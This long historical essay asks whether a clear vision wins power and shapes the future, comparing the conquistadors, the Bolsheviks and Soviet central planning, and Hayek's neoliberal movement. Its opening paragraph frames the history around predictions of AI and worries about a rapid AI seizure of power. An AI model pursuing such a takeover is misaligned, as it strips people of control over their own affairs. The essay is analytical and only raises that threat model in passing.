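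A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions drew on Restall and Sharman to argue that Cortés and Pizarro never really conquered Mexico and Peru. In the reader's account, they destroyed two young and unpopular empires with local help, and did much worse against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture. Kokotajlo answered that what matters is when the losers can no longer drive the invaders out. If that happens within a few years, it makes little difference that the consequences take a century to arrive. His answer gives good reason to worry about a rapid seizure of power by AI, but it also implies that winning power and shaping what comes afterwards are separate achievements.

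Albuquerque came closer than Cortés to having a long-run vision. He and his king had a definite aim, Portuguese control of the Indian Ocean trade, and he pursued it for the rest of his life. Much of it came about, but he failed to take Aden in 1513, which left rival merchants a route through the Red Sea. Two years later, his opponents at court had him replaced as governor.

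## The Bolsheviks in 1917 and the planned economy that followed

The Bolsheviks, a radical wing of Russia's Marxists, wanted to abolish private ownership, social classes and eventually the state, and they had written down how they meant to begin. They had only about 24,000 members when the tsar fell in February 1917, according to RemNote's study guide *Russian Revolution*. Eight months later they took over the government. If a small group with a clear vision can beat rivals who start with far more of everything else, the Bolsheviks are the most likely historical example.

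The party grew enormously in between. RemNote puts its membership at about 200,000 by September, Borisov-Rebel at 300,000 by October, and 1914-1918-Online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Russian Empire)* (2014) at 350,000 in the autumn. It was still much smaller than the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), who drew most of their support from peasants. In November Russians voted for a Constituent Assembly, which was to write a new constitution.

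| | Members in autumn 1917 | Share of the vote in November |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist Revolutionaries | 1,000,000 | 39.5% |
| Bolsheviks | 350,000 | 22.5% |
| Mensheviks (moderate Marxists) | 200,000 | 3.2% |
| Cadets (liberals) | about 70,000 (August) | 4.5% |

The Bolsheviks lost the national election a few weeks after taking power, and they shut down the Constituent Assembly in January 1918. But their supporters were well placed to help them take power. According to Read (2014), in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, people in 90% of the country hardly knew of the Bolsheviks as late as August 1917, but the party had strong support in the major cities and in the army units of the north-west, close to the seat of government.

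### Lenin's party and its programme

Vladimir Lenin set out his theory of the party in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). He argued that no revolutionary movement can last without a stable group of leaders, and that it needs them more as more people join spontaneously. He thought that under the tsar these leaders had to be full-time revolutionaries trained to evade the police. He also thought a mass organisation could not keep secrets, so a small one should handle all secret work, such as drafting leaflets and appointing local leaders.

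Lenin thought that leaving the secret work to a few professional revolutionaries would allow more people to take part. If a dozen professionals ran the illegal press and thousands of people read it and passed it on, the police would soon see that prosecuting someone over every copy was pointless. Adapting Archimedes, he wrote, "Give us an organisation of revolutionaries, and we will overturn Russia".

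Lenin's programme for 1917 was just as definite. On 4 April, the day after he returned from exile, he read out ten points, the April Theses, which he published as *The Tasks of the Proletariat in the Present Revolution*. They ruled out any support for the Provisional Government, the cabinet that had replaced the tsar. Lenin wanted power to pass to the soviets, the councils that workers and soldiers had elected. The state would own all land, and the soviets would control production and a single national bank. He also wanted to abolish the police, the bureaucracy and the standing army, and to pay no official more than a competent worker earned.

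In his speech, Lenin admitted that his party was only a small minority in most soviets, and told it to argue patiently until that changed. Georgy Plekhanov, who had done more than anyone to bring Marxism to Russia, called the speech "raving".

### From April to October

The theses helped the Bolsheviks most by ruling out support for the Provisional Government, which went on fighting Germany and put off elections and land reform. Read explains that leading SRs and Mensheviks joined it in May mainly to keep the country united and avoid a civil war. They then shared the blame as prices rose and the war went badly, while the Bolsheviks, who had stayed out, could criticise everything.

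The party nearly lost this advantage in July. (These dates follow the old Russian calendar, thirteen days behind the modern one.) Armed sailors, soldiers and workers filled the streets of Petrograd, then the capital. Local Bolsheviks had encouraged them against the wishes of the party's Central Committee, but no party was willing to lead an uprising. The government accused Lenin of being a German agent and jailed many of his colleagues. Lenin went into hiding.

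A failed coup from the right rescued the Bolsheviks. In late August General Lavr Kornilov moved troops towards Petrograd, and the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, armed supporters of the soviet to stop him. Officers now hated Kerensky for betraying Kornilov, and the left distrusted him for having worked with Kornilov. Within about a week, the Petrograd and Moscow soviets had swung to the Bolsheviks.

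In mid-September Lenin demanded an immediate uprising, but the Central Committee dismissed the demand. On 10 October it voted ten to two for an uprising, but then did little about it. Local leaders had found that workers and soldiers would fight to defend the soviets, but not to put one party in power before a national congress of soviets due later that month.

The Bolsheviks therefore acted through the Petrograd Soviet. Its Military Revolutionary Committee took control of most of the city's garrison, which the government was planning to send to the front. On 24 October Kerensky closed the Bolshevik newspapers and sent troops to secure strong points in the city. The committee's forces took these over, usually by persuading the troops there. Before dawn the next day, Lenin pushed the party to turn this defence into an attack, and by the following night the ministers were under arrest.

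### Discipline or openness?

The older view is that the Bolsheviks won because they had a clear aim and central direction. Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017) describes how Soviet historians credited a disciplined party under a brilliant leader, while many Western historians blamed a small, united group for carrying out a coup. According to Smith in *Year One in Petrograd*, the historians Richard Pipes and Martin Malia revived the hostile version in the 1990s.

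Lenin also wrote, in *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920), that the Bolsheviks could not have kept power for two and a half months without discipline, though he gave equal weight to working-class support. But he was explaining the victory afterwards to foreign communists, and he wanted them to learn from his methods.

The historian Alexander Rabinowitch grew up hearing from Russian exiles that October had been a coup by fanatics. In a lecture, Rabinowitch (2010) recalled long lunches at which the guests, including Kerensky, agreed on that and argued about everything else. He changed his mind after reading the party's own minutes, which described how a small conspiracy had grown into a mass party whose leaders disagreed on basic policy and whose branches often acted independently. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power*, he concluded that the party succeeded because it was flexible, open and responsive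 to popular moods.

The Bolsheviks benefited in 1917 from not always following Lenin. After the July defeat, he wanted to give up on the soviets and prepare for an uprising by the party alone. The Petrograd Bolsheviks knew that workers and soldiers still trusted the soviets, so they kept working inside them, which is how they later came to control the garrison. Rabinowitch has also considered many times whether the party could have won if it had obeyed Lenin's demand for an uprising in September, and has always concluded that it would have suffered a worse defeat than in July.

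But Rabinowitch himself concedes, in a passage quoted by the blog Resolute Reader (2025), that the Bolsheviks were more united than any major rival and that this was a key factor in their effectiveness. The party's flexibility helped it bring down Kerensky, but Lenin's determination explains why the Bolsheviks then ruled alone. Most delegates arriving for the congress of soviets seemed ready to form a coalition of all the socialist parties. The attack on the government the night before destroyed that goodwill, and even the Bolsheviks' closest allies refused at first to join them. This left Lenin at the head of an entirely Bolshevik government, as he had wanted.

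The best check against survivorship bias is to look at rivals who lost. The Mensheviks were Marxists who shared the Bolsheviks' long-run vision of a classless society, but they believed Russia had to go through a capitalist stage first. Haynes argues in *Was there a parliamentary alternative in Russia in 1917?* that the Mensheviks and the SRs held on to the idea of a "bourgeois" revolution even after deciding that it was impossible to work with the bourgeoisie. The Mensheviks' vision was clear enough to guide their decisions, but those decisions led them away from power.

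The collapse of the state also made it much easier for the Bolsheviks to take power. Read repeats an old remark that they found power lying in the streets and picked it up, rather than seizing it. They won followers partly by setting aside their own programme. They let peasants take land for themselves although they wanted the state to own it, and promised peace although they expected civil war to follow. Many of the people who brought them to power therefore did not share their vision, or even know what it was.

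The Bolsheviks beat rivals who had been much stronger than them in February. By October they were no longer the weaker side in Petrograd, because they had persuaded most of the soldiers there to follow the soviet. I think their vision mattered most in the spring, when it kept them out of a government that was about to fail. But staying out would have left them on the margins if that government had made peace and given peasants the land.

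### The society that Lenin pictured

Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* while in hiding in 1917. In it, he describes a first stage in which the whole of society becomes "a single office and a single factory", with equal work and equal pay. Armed workers would supervise production and keep the accounts. He thought capitalism had made these tasks so simple that anyone who could read and knew the four rules of arithmetic could do them.

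As everyone learned to take part in administration, obeying the basic rules of social life would become a habit. The state existed to hold down one class on behalf of another, so it would wither away once there were no classes. In the second stage people would work according to their ability and take what they needed.

Lenin refused to say how long any of this would take, because he thought nobody had the evidence to answer. That was sensible. The more serious gap was that he explained how workers would record what the factories produced, but not how they would decide what to produce.

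The new government moved in the opposite direction almost at once, setting up the Cheka, a secret police force, within two months. Smith recounts that Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, who had voted against the uprising, led a group of moderate Bolsheviks who feared that ruling alone would lead to "political terror", which it did. Lenin had imagined elected officials, but the party soon appointed them instead. In 1921, after years of civil war, Lenin had to allow private trade again to revive the economy.

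Rabinowitch found that the Bolsheviks took office with no plan for governing. During their first year, constant emergencies shaped their institutions more than ideology did, because their main concern was to survive. Lenin also believed that revolution in Russia would set off revolutions in more advanced countries, and that the Russian one could not survive without them. No lasting revolution followed in those countries, but the Soviet state survived for more than seventy years.

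### How the five-year plans worked

Lenin died in 1924. By the end of the decade, his successor, Joseph Stalin, had suppressed most private trade and brought industry under a central plan. The first five-year plan officially began in October 1928, and the government declared it complete at the end of 1932, nine months early.

Political leaders first chose priorities such as steel, coal and machinery. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned these into output targets. Ministries divided the targets among factories, factories asked for the supplies they would need, and the requests went back up to Gosplan.

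Gosplan then drew up a material balance for each important product. It listed the expected supply from new output, stocks and imports against every use, including other factories, building work, exports and households. If the uses exceeded the supply, planners had to raise output or cut somebody's allocation.

A change to one balance upset others. Suppose that planners want 10 million extra tonnes of steel for construction. Each tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for rails and machinery. The extra steel needs 10 million tonnes of coal, which needs another 1 million tonnes of steel, which needs another 1 million tonnes of coal, and so on. Steel output has to rise in total by

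10 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11.1 million tonnes.

This takes a line of arithmetic for two products, but with hundreds, clerks could not work through all the knock-on effects by hand before the year began. They usually stopped after a round or two and closed the remaining gaps by assuming that factories would use less material, or by cutting supplies to low-priority users such as makers of clothes and furniture.

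Soviet factories got their actual orders from the annual and quarterly plans, which officials revised throughout the year as shortages appeared. In practice, production was planned only months ahead, and the five-year plan was closer to a statement of ambition.

The first plan's targets were very ambitious, and Stalin raised some of them further. The pig iron target rose from 10 million tonnes to 17 million, an amount the Soviet Union did not produce in a year until after the Second World War.

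| | 1927–28 | Original target for 1932–33 | Output in 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal (million tonnes) | 35 | 75 | 64 |
| Oil (million tonnes) | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| Pig iron (million tonnes) | 3.3 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Steel (million tonnes) | 4.0 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 5 | 22 | 13.5 |

This growth was rapid but fell far short of the plan. Farming hardly followed the plan at all. Only about a fifth of peasant households were to join collective farms, but by March 1930 officials had forced more than half to join. Stalin then blamed local officials for their excesses, most of the new members left, and the state forced them back in over the next few years.

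### Growth and famine

According to official statistics, national income grew by almost 15% a year between 1928 and 1940. The American economist Abram Bergson recalculated output for 1928 to 1937 and found that it grew by 5.5% a year in 1937 prices but 11.9% in 1928 prices.

Both of Bergson's figures can be correct. Suppose an economy produces 100 tonnes of grain every year while its output of machines rises from 10 to 50. If grain costs 1 a tonne and a machine costs 5, as it might when machines are scarce, total output more than doubles, from 150 to 350. If a machine costs 1, as it might once factories can make them easily, total output rises only from 110 to 150. Soviet planners expanded the industries whose products had been most expensive at the start, so early prices make growth look faster than later prices do.

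Growth later slowed, from nearly 6% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the early 1980s by the CIA's estimates. Much of the early growth had come from moving peasants into factories and raising the share of output invested, and neither could continue forever.

The planned economy caused enormous human suffering. The state needed grain to feed the growing cities and to trade abroad for machinery, and collective farms made the grain easier to take. Officials deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, or rich peasants, in 1930 and 1931. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the number of cattle fell by almost half. After a poor harvest in 1932, the state kept seizing grain and exporting some of it.

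By most estimates, between five and nine million people died in the famine that followed, including about 4 million in Ukraine and about 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, where the government had forced herders to settle. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation or was determined to extract grain whatever the consequences. In early 1933 he barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, which is hard to defend as economic policy.

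Leaders can steer without good forecasts if they keep measuring how far they are from their goal, but Stalin punished people for measuring. A 1937 census counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than he had led the public to expect. The government suppressed the results, arrested the statisticians in charge and shot some of them. This was part of a wider terror in which the state executed more than 681,000 people in two years, a figure Harker also gives.

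### What planners could not know

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had predicted trouble in a 1920 article on economic calculation under socialism. Suppose a factory can make a turbine with 10 tonnes of steel and 2,000 hours of work, or with 6 tonnes and 3,000 hours. The second method saves 4 tonnes of steel but takes 1,000 more hours, so it is better only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 250 hours of work. An engineer can't tell whether it is, because that depends on what else people could do with the steel and the time. In a market, prices reflect those other uses. If the state owns all the steel, nobody buys or sells it, so planners have no real price to consult.

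The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate a market. The board would set a price for each material and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. It would then raise the price of any material that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. In theory, this would solve Mises's problem.

Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises's ideas who later organised a movement for free markets, thought Lange had assumed away the hard part of planning, which was gathering the necessary knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that most useful economic knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which boat is about to sail half-empty, and a foreman knows which machine is likely to break. Nobody could gather all these facts in one office before they went out of date,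 and the people who know them often cannot put them in a report.

Hayek's example was tin. If a mine fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know why.

Lange's followers can fairly say that the Soviet Union never tried his scheme, since its prices stayed fixed for years. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered how to calculate the values of scarce materials while working out the best plan. But his method requires accurate information about what each factory can do, and managers had good reasons to hide it. Planners usually based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who revealed spare capacity would face a harder target. Targets also distorted what factories made. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible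 because planners measured output by weight.

The political scientist James Scott extended the argument beyond prices in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials can manage only what they can record, so they simplify the world to make it easier to count, tax and control. Scott begins with foresters in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Germany who replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones often did much worse, because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil healthy. Simplified plans for societies fail similarly when they ignore what Scott calls *metis*, the practical knowledge that people gain from long experience of a particular place.

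Scott's Soviet examples include an enormous wheat farm that three Americans helped to plan from a Chicago hotel room, without having seen the land. He thinks such schemes become disasters when four conditions are present: officials who want to simplify society, strong confidence in science and planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. The first two exist in many countries, so a detailed vision is dangerous mainly when nobody can stop the people who hold it.

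Mises and Hayek explain why planned factories wasted so much, but their argument does not by itself predict a famine. Soviet leaders knew that peasants were starving and chose to keep taking grain. The knowledge problem also does not rule out growth under planning, because a wasteful economy can still expand if it invests enough.

### Steel and tanks

The Second World War gives defenders of planning a strong reply. In February 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was "fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries" and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded ten years and four months later. By then, Soviet steel output had risen from about 4 million tonnes a year to 18 million. The government moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of the German army's path, and in 1942 the country built more than twice as many tanks as Germany.

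Central planning works unusually well in wartime, when the government has one overriding goal, can measure output by counting tanks, and can ignore what consumers want. Market economies also control prices and ration materials during wars. Read traces the resemblance between Soviet planning and war economies to the First World War, which inspired Stalin and many of those around him. Its influence shows in the Soviet system's heavy industry and vast military. The war economy of 1914 to 1917 may therefore have shaped the planned economy as much as *The State and Revolution* did.

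Stalin's ten-year forecast was impressive, though he made it before Hitler came to power and could not have known who would attack or when. His short-range judgement was disastrous. He had thousands of his own officers shot or imprisoned in the late 1930s, and in the spring of 1941 he dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. American and British supplies also helped the Soviet Union, adding roughly a tenth to its resources in the later years of the war.

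Economists disagree about whether Russia needed Stalin's plans to industrialise. Robert Allen argued in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that high investment and demanding output targets sped up growth, but that forcing peasants onto collective farms added little. Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues compared Stalin's economy with a continuation of the trends under the last tsar. They found that Soviet citizens were much worse off up to 1940 than they would have been on the old path, and that later generations gained moderately at most. Such comparisons cannot show whether Russia would have built enough tanks by 1942 if it had grown in some other way.

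### Power without the pictured future

The Bolsheviks had more influence over the future than Cortés or Albuquerque. They set out to end private ownership of factories, and for about sixty years hardly any Soviet citizen owned one. They could do this because the state only had to seize the factories and forbid people to own them. The rest of Lenin's vision depended on how people would behave afterwards. Workers would run the administration themselves, and coercion would become unnecessary. Instead the state grew until it employed nearly everyone, and it needed the police to stay in power.

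Scott judges collective farms a failure at growing food but a success at letting the state decide what peasants planted and how much of the harvest it took. A policy could strengthen the people in charge without bringing the promised abundance any closer, so they had little reason to give it up.

The party's power also did not protect the people who had won it. In 1922, Stalin was one of six men who sat with Lenin on the Politburo, the party's highest committee. He later had three of the other five shot: Kamenev, Zinoviev and Alexei Rykov. Mikhail Tomsky killed himself when he expected to be next, and a Soviet agent murdered Leon Trotsky in Mexico in 1940.

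## Hayek's long campaign for market liberalism

Friedrich Hayek expected his side to wait decades for power, whereas Lenin's party had taken it eight months after the tsar fell. Hayek had argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge they needed, and he wanted to revive liberalism in the older European sense of free markets, the rule of law and limited government. Historians often call the revived version neoliberalism, although most of its supporters reject the name. Hayek believed liberals were losing to socialists because they no longer offered a picture of a future worth working for.

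### How Hayek thought ideas became policy

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek claimed that socialism had never begun as a workers' movement. He argued that theorists developed it and intellectuals then spent years persuading workers to adopt it. He called these intellectuals "professional secondhand dealers in ideas", meaning people such as journalists, teachers, clergy, novelists and broadcasters, who spread ideas without necessarily having any of their own.

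Hayek thought intellectuals had power because most people learn about events and theories only through them. They decide which facts seem important and which experts become famous. They know too little to judge each idea on its merits, so they favour the ones that fit their general picture of the world. Their employers can't fully control them. Hayek observed that newspapers with capitalist owners had often moved opinion towards socialism because the staff believed in it. He thought conservatives wasted their efforts by appealing directly to voters.

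Hayek did not say exactly how long the process takes, but his dates allow a rough estimate. He thought socialist ideals had won over the more active intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century and in England by about the First World War. Social Democrats first led a German government in 1918, and Britain's Labour Party won its first majority in 1945, so roughly twenty to thirty years passed between winning over the intellectuals and winning power. That is about how long it takes a student to become a senior politician. Margaret Thatcher was 23 when Hayek's essay appeared and 53 when she became prime minister.

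Liberals could influence current policy only by seeming practical to the people in charge, which discouraged them from thinking about a different society. Socialists had less to lose by describing one, and doing so attracted ambitious young people and changed what moderates found reasonable. If one person wants the state to own every factory and nobody wants it to own fewer than it does now, state ownership of half of them looks like a fair compromise. Hayek concluded that liberals needed a utopia of their own and people willing to defend it "however small may be the prospects of its early realization".

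Hayek's account is close to the claim that vision brings power, but it complicates that claim in two ways. He thought ideas often spread more widely when they were vague, and gave equality as an example. He believed nobody could clearly picture the society it would lead to, but anyone could ask whether a new law made people more equal. People can therefore use an ideal to rank present choices without knowing what society it would produce. He also expected socialists in power to produce something completely different from what they wanted, so he thought their vision brought them power but not influence over the future.

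The essay is one-sided as history. Workers had their own reasons to support socialist parties, including low wages, unemployment and the experience of two world wars. Hayek was also trying to recruit people to a campaign he had already started, so he had reason to exaggerate what intellectuals could do.

### The first meeting

*Mont Pèlerin 1947* (Caldwell, 2020) describes how Hayek's campaign nearly failed at the start. In August 1945 Hayek asked the William Volker Charities Fund, a foundation in Kansas City, for $500,000 to create an international academy of liberal thinkers. The fund's president, Harold Luhnow, turned him down within a month.

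Hayek found other money by luck. A well-connected Swiss businessman, Albert Hunold, had raised funds for a journal that the economist Wilhelm Röpke was going to edit. By Hayek's account, the plan collapsed when Hunold demanded control of the journal's contents, and Hayek reconciled the two men so that he could use the money for a meeting. Luhnow then offered to pay the Americans' travel costs.

In January 1947 Luhnow reported that some of his directors had objected strongly to some names on the guest list. He wanted a committee to vet the guests, but Hayek had already invited them. Hayek replied that the meeting was hardly worth holding without the Americans, and that a delay might lose him the Swiss money. Luhnow agreed to pay for all eleven people Hayek named, but asked him to invite others. Five people from Luhnow's list came, three of them from the new Foundation for Economic Education.

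The group met for ten days that April at a hotel on Mont Pèlerin, above Lake Geneva. Shammas, in *Burying Mont Pèlerin*, puts attendance at 36, while Mirowski (2014), in *The Political Movement that Dared not Speak its own Name*, counts 39. The attendees included Ludwig von Mises, Karl Popper and the young Milton Friedman. The group named itself the Mont Pelerin Society, and eight of its members have won the Nobel Prize in economics, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker Fund*.

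They agreed more about what they opposed than what they wanted. Caldwell quotes Mises dismissing Röpke as an "outright interventionist", while Popper thought the meeting needed some socialists. Hayek did not try to settle such disputes quickly. He told Luhnow that he expected no immediate results and that pursuing them was unlikely to change the general trend of opinion. He wanted scholars to work out a philosophy of freedom first.

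### A chicken farmer's think tank

The Society published no programme, so others had to carry its members' ideas to the public. Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read a condensed version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in *Reader's Digest* and asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told Fisher to reach teachers and writers first, because politicians would follow, according to Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016).

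Fisher made his money by bringing factory-farmed chicken to Britain, and founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London in 1955. The institute published short works that applied free-market economics to current problems, written for the kind of people Hayek had described. By 1987 it had produced more than 300 of these works and had 250 large corporate supporters, but its annual budget was only about £1.6 million in 2016 money.

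In 1981 Fisher set up the Atlas Economic Research Foundation to help people start similar institutes elsewhere. By 2014 it listed 495 affiliated think tanks in 96 countries, according to Mirowski. He sees the whole network as one organised "thought collective", with the Society at the centre, surrounded by sympathetic university departments, then by foundations that paid for research and recruitment, and finally by think tanks. The Volker Fund kept a directory of friendly intellectuals, which had 1,841 names by 1956.

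For more than twenty years these efforts had little visible effect on policy. Welfare states grew, and Ralph Harris, who ran the IEA, remembered his colleagues as a "scorned, dismissed, heretical minority".

### Inflation and the ideas lying around

In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in Britain, the United States and other rich countries. Many economists had expected that governments could trade somewhat higher inflation for more jobs. Friedman had warned in 1967 that this trade-off would not last, because people would come to expect the inflation.

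Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

If people expect stable prices and the government lets inflation rise to 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 3%. Once workers and firms expect 4% inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%. The government then needs 8% inflation to get unemployment back to 3%, and 12% once people expect 8%. If it instead cuts inflation from 8% to 4% while people still expect 8%, unemployment rises to 7%.

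Events seemed to confirm this, although a fourfold rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 would have pushed up both inflation and unemployment anyway. Friedman's success also owed little to a utopian vision. He had made a correct technical prediction, and another economist, Edmund Phelps, had independently reached much the same conclusion.

In a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought a thinker's job was to develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians needed them. Hayek expected opinion to change slowly and politicians to follow, whereas Friedman thought policy could change suddenly if somebody had prepared a workable proposal. Friedman's theory requires less foresight, because nobody has to predict which crisis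 will come or when.

The move to floating exchange rates fits Friedman's theory well. He had argued since the early 1950s that governments should let currencies rise and fall freely. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold at a fixed price, which brought down the postwar system of fixed rates. Within two years the main currencies were floating.

But a crisis does not always favour the same idea. Governments first responded to inflation by controlling prices and wages, as President Richard Nixon did in 1971 and Edward Heath, Britain's Conservative prime minister, did in 1972. Two members of the Mont Pelerin Society, Paul McCracken and Herbert Stein, helped to run Nixon's controls. Market liberals got their chance only after controls had failed to stop inflation.

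That chance came around 1979. Paul Volcker, the new head of the American central bank, restricted the money supply to bring down inflation, which peaked at 14.8% in March 1980 and was below 3% by 1983. Thatcher took office in May 1979, and Americans elected Ronald Reagan the following year. At a party meeting in the late 1970s, Thatcher had pulled out a copy of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty*, told her colleagues, "This is what we believe", and banged it down on the table. In the decade after she took office, her government sold off large state-owned companies and cut the top rate of tax on earnings from 83% to 40%.

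Chile had gone further, but under a dictatorship. Chilean economists trained at the University of Chicago had an economic plan ready, as Friedman recommended, when General Augusto Pinochet seized power in 1973, and he later put them in charge of the economy. But soldiers, rather than intellectuals persuaded by its ideas, made the plan policy.

### A model for other movements

Vaughan presented this history as a case study for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. In about forty years, the neoliberals had gone from outcasts to the dominant force in economics. The main lessons Vaughan drew were to seek academic influence, support talented thinkers and offer an inspiring vision of the future. The essay also praises the neoliberals' patience in avoiding party politics and keeping alternatives ready.

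Vaughan warns that successful movements rewrite their histories, and that much of this movement's history came from the neoliberals themselves. The essay also quotes the historian Daniel Stedman Jones, who thinks luck and opportunism mattered most. In his view, Thatcher might have lost power if Labour had chosen a more moderate leader or if the Falklands War had not happened. A utopia can also stop people from noticing evidence. Vaughan cites Stedman Jones's argument that an uncritical faith in markets led to the 2008 financial crisis, but doubts that one set of policies can explain it.

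Another reader denied that Hayek had been the architect. The Chicago economists relied heavily on statistics and mathematical models, which Hayek's Austrian school distrusted, and most of them had few links to organised campaigning. To this reader, the movement's growth looked more like one of the unplanned orders Hayek described than like a plan being carried out. This is a good objection to copying Hayek's strategy, but a less effective one against the more modest idea that a shared aim helps people who work separately.

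Another reader asked whether neoliberalism had spread simply because it described the world better. Someone replied with the story of the doctor who discovered that handwashing prevented infections. He explained it badly and his colleagues ignored him, but doctors started washing their hands a few decades later. If the neoliberals were right about inflation, their campaign may only have led governments to accept the idea sooner.

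People also use the word "neoliberal" for different things, as Stefan Schubert pointed out in a 2022 comment on *EA should learn from the Neoliberal movement*. Some who now call themselves neoliberals want a generous safety net, which Mises would certainly have opposed. A broad enough definition makes almost any government's policy look like a success for Hayek.

The Hewlett Foundation, an American foundation, has tried to repeat Hayek's strategy against neoliberalism, committing about $60 million to replacing it with a new economic outlook. According to an Econlib piece that draws on an article by the historian Quinn Slobodian, several contributors to a 2019 journal issue that Hewlett supported had jobs in Joe Biden's administration less than two years later. The Econlib writer, a member of the Mont Pelerin Society, doubts that this resembles Hayek's campaign, because Hayek's side waited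 more than thirty years for friendly politicians and its leading thinkers rarely took office. Hewlett's network gained power much faster, but voters replaced that administration after one term.

### Money, or a tradition that never died?

Critics often attribute the neoliberals' success to rich donors. American businesses that hated Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal had obvious reasons to fund economists who opposed it. Chicago economists argued that monopolies did relatively little harm and that trade unions had too much power, which suited these donors. Donors also paid for professorships and supported promising students when universities were reluctant to appoint free-market economists. When Hayek moved to Chicago in 1950, an outside foundation paid his salary.

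*Scaling the Heights*, a sympathetic history by the Society's former secretary Eamonn Butler, denies that the Society was ever a conspiracy of the rich. Hayek struggled to raise money in 1947, and the Society has been short of it ever since. Shammas, who is no admirer, found the same in the archives. When Friedman wanted to bring the Society's leaders together in 1971, a foundation built on an oil fortune gave him $4,500, less than he had hoped for. But these facts concern only the Society, and the think tanks and university posts around it cost far more and did much more to reach the public.

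Donors did not always get what they paid for. Luhnow wanted an American version of *The Road to Serfdom*, so he funded a research project at Chicago under the economist Aaron Director. Director never wrote the book, but Caldwell credits the project with helping to create the Chicago School. Businesses already had plenty of money in the 1950s and 1960s, when governments were growing, so donations alone cannot explain why policy changed in about 1980. They may explain why free-market economists had so many proposals and trained people ready by then.

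Like Hayek, the American writer Henry George had a clear vision. His *Progress and Poverty* (1879) sold millions of copies and proposed replacing other taxes with a single tax on land value. He had a large following, and many economists still respect his argument, as Friedman did. But hardly any government adopted the full plan. Landowners had strong reason to oppose it, and no crisis made it look like the obvious remedy.

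Another explanation is that market liberalism had never gone away. One of Vaughan's readers observed that its ideals were already part of the American constitution and political culture, and that the movement did less well in continental Europe. Mirowski thinks this misunderstands what was new. Classical liberals thought markets grow naturally if the state keeps order, while neoliberals wanted a strong state to build markets and protect them from voters. He may be right about the theorists, but Reagan's speeches appealed to a love of liberty that Americans had long before 1947.

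Pressure for markets also came from the left. In the 1960s young American radicals attacked government bureaucracies as well as large corporations. In Britain the economist E. F. Schumacher, a critic of state-run industry, promoted small private firms in which workers would share control. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed a law deregulating airlines, and he appointed Volcker the next year. In 1981 France elected a socialist president who nationalised banks and large companies, but two years later pressure on the currency led him to turn to austerity.

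Even parties of the left turned to markets, perhaps because Hayek had changed opinion across the political spectrum, as he planned, or perhaps because inflation and international competition left governments few other choices. The French example favours the second explanation, because the government turned to markets only after trying the alternative. But economic pressure cannot explain why Thatcher chose to sell the telephone company, so ideas probably influenced which reforms governments chose more than their decision to reform.

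### Members who thought they had failed

Hayek was unsure that the Society had mattered. In 1971 Friedman tried to close it with a party for its twenty-fifth anniversary, complaining that it had become too large and that too few members were serious thinkers. The other leaders refused, and Hayek voted with them. But in 1973 he told members that he dared not say events would have gone very differently without the Society. DeSmog's *The Mont Pelerin Society (MPS)* quotes a 1995 history of the Society that similarly found "no demonstrably proven role in world affairs".

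Friedman was also disappointed by members who reached high office. In a 1981 letter that Shammas found, he wrote that they had "invariably departed from the principles" of the Society. Keith Joseph had turned down an experiment with school vouchers, one of Friedman's favourite proposals. Enoch Powell had expanded Britain's National Health Service. These men knew the Society's ideas and had power, but in government they had to satisfy colleagues and voters.

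The complaints continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 Friedman calculated that American government spending had risen from 25% of national income in 1950 to almost 45%. Gary Becker, a Chicago economist who had recently been the Society's president, also said that government was still growing. At the fiftieth anniversary in 1997, another leading member, Edwin Feulner, said that ideas are "decisive, but not self-implementing". Central planning had been discredited, but regulation had taken its place. The Society had also failed to win over the secondhand dealers in ideas. The Society member at Econlib thinks that most journalists were socialists even at the height of Thatcher's and Reagan's success.

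Mirowski finds this talk of failure absurd, given the movement's money and its prominence in public life. In his view, neoliberals wanted to take over the state and redesign it, so a large state is no evidence that they lost. Friedman probably meant what he wrote in his private letters, but he judged politicians by a very demanding standard. In his memoirs he said the Society had contributed substantially to the change in the climate of opinion.

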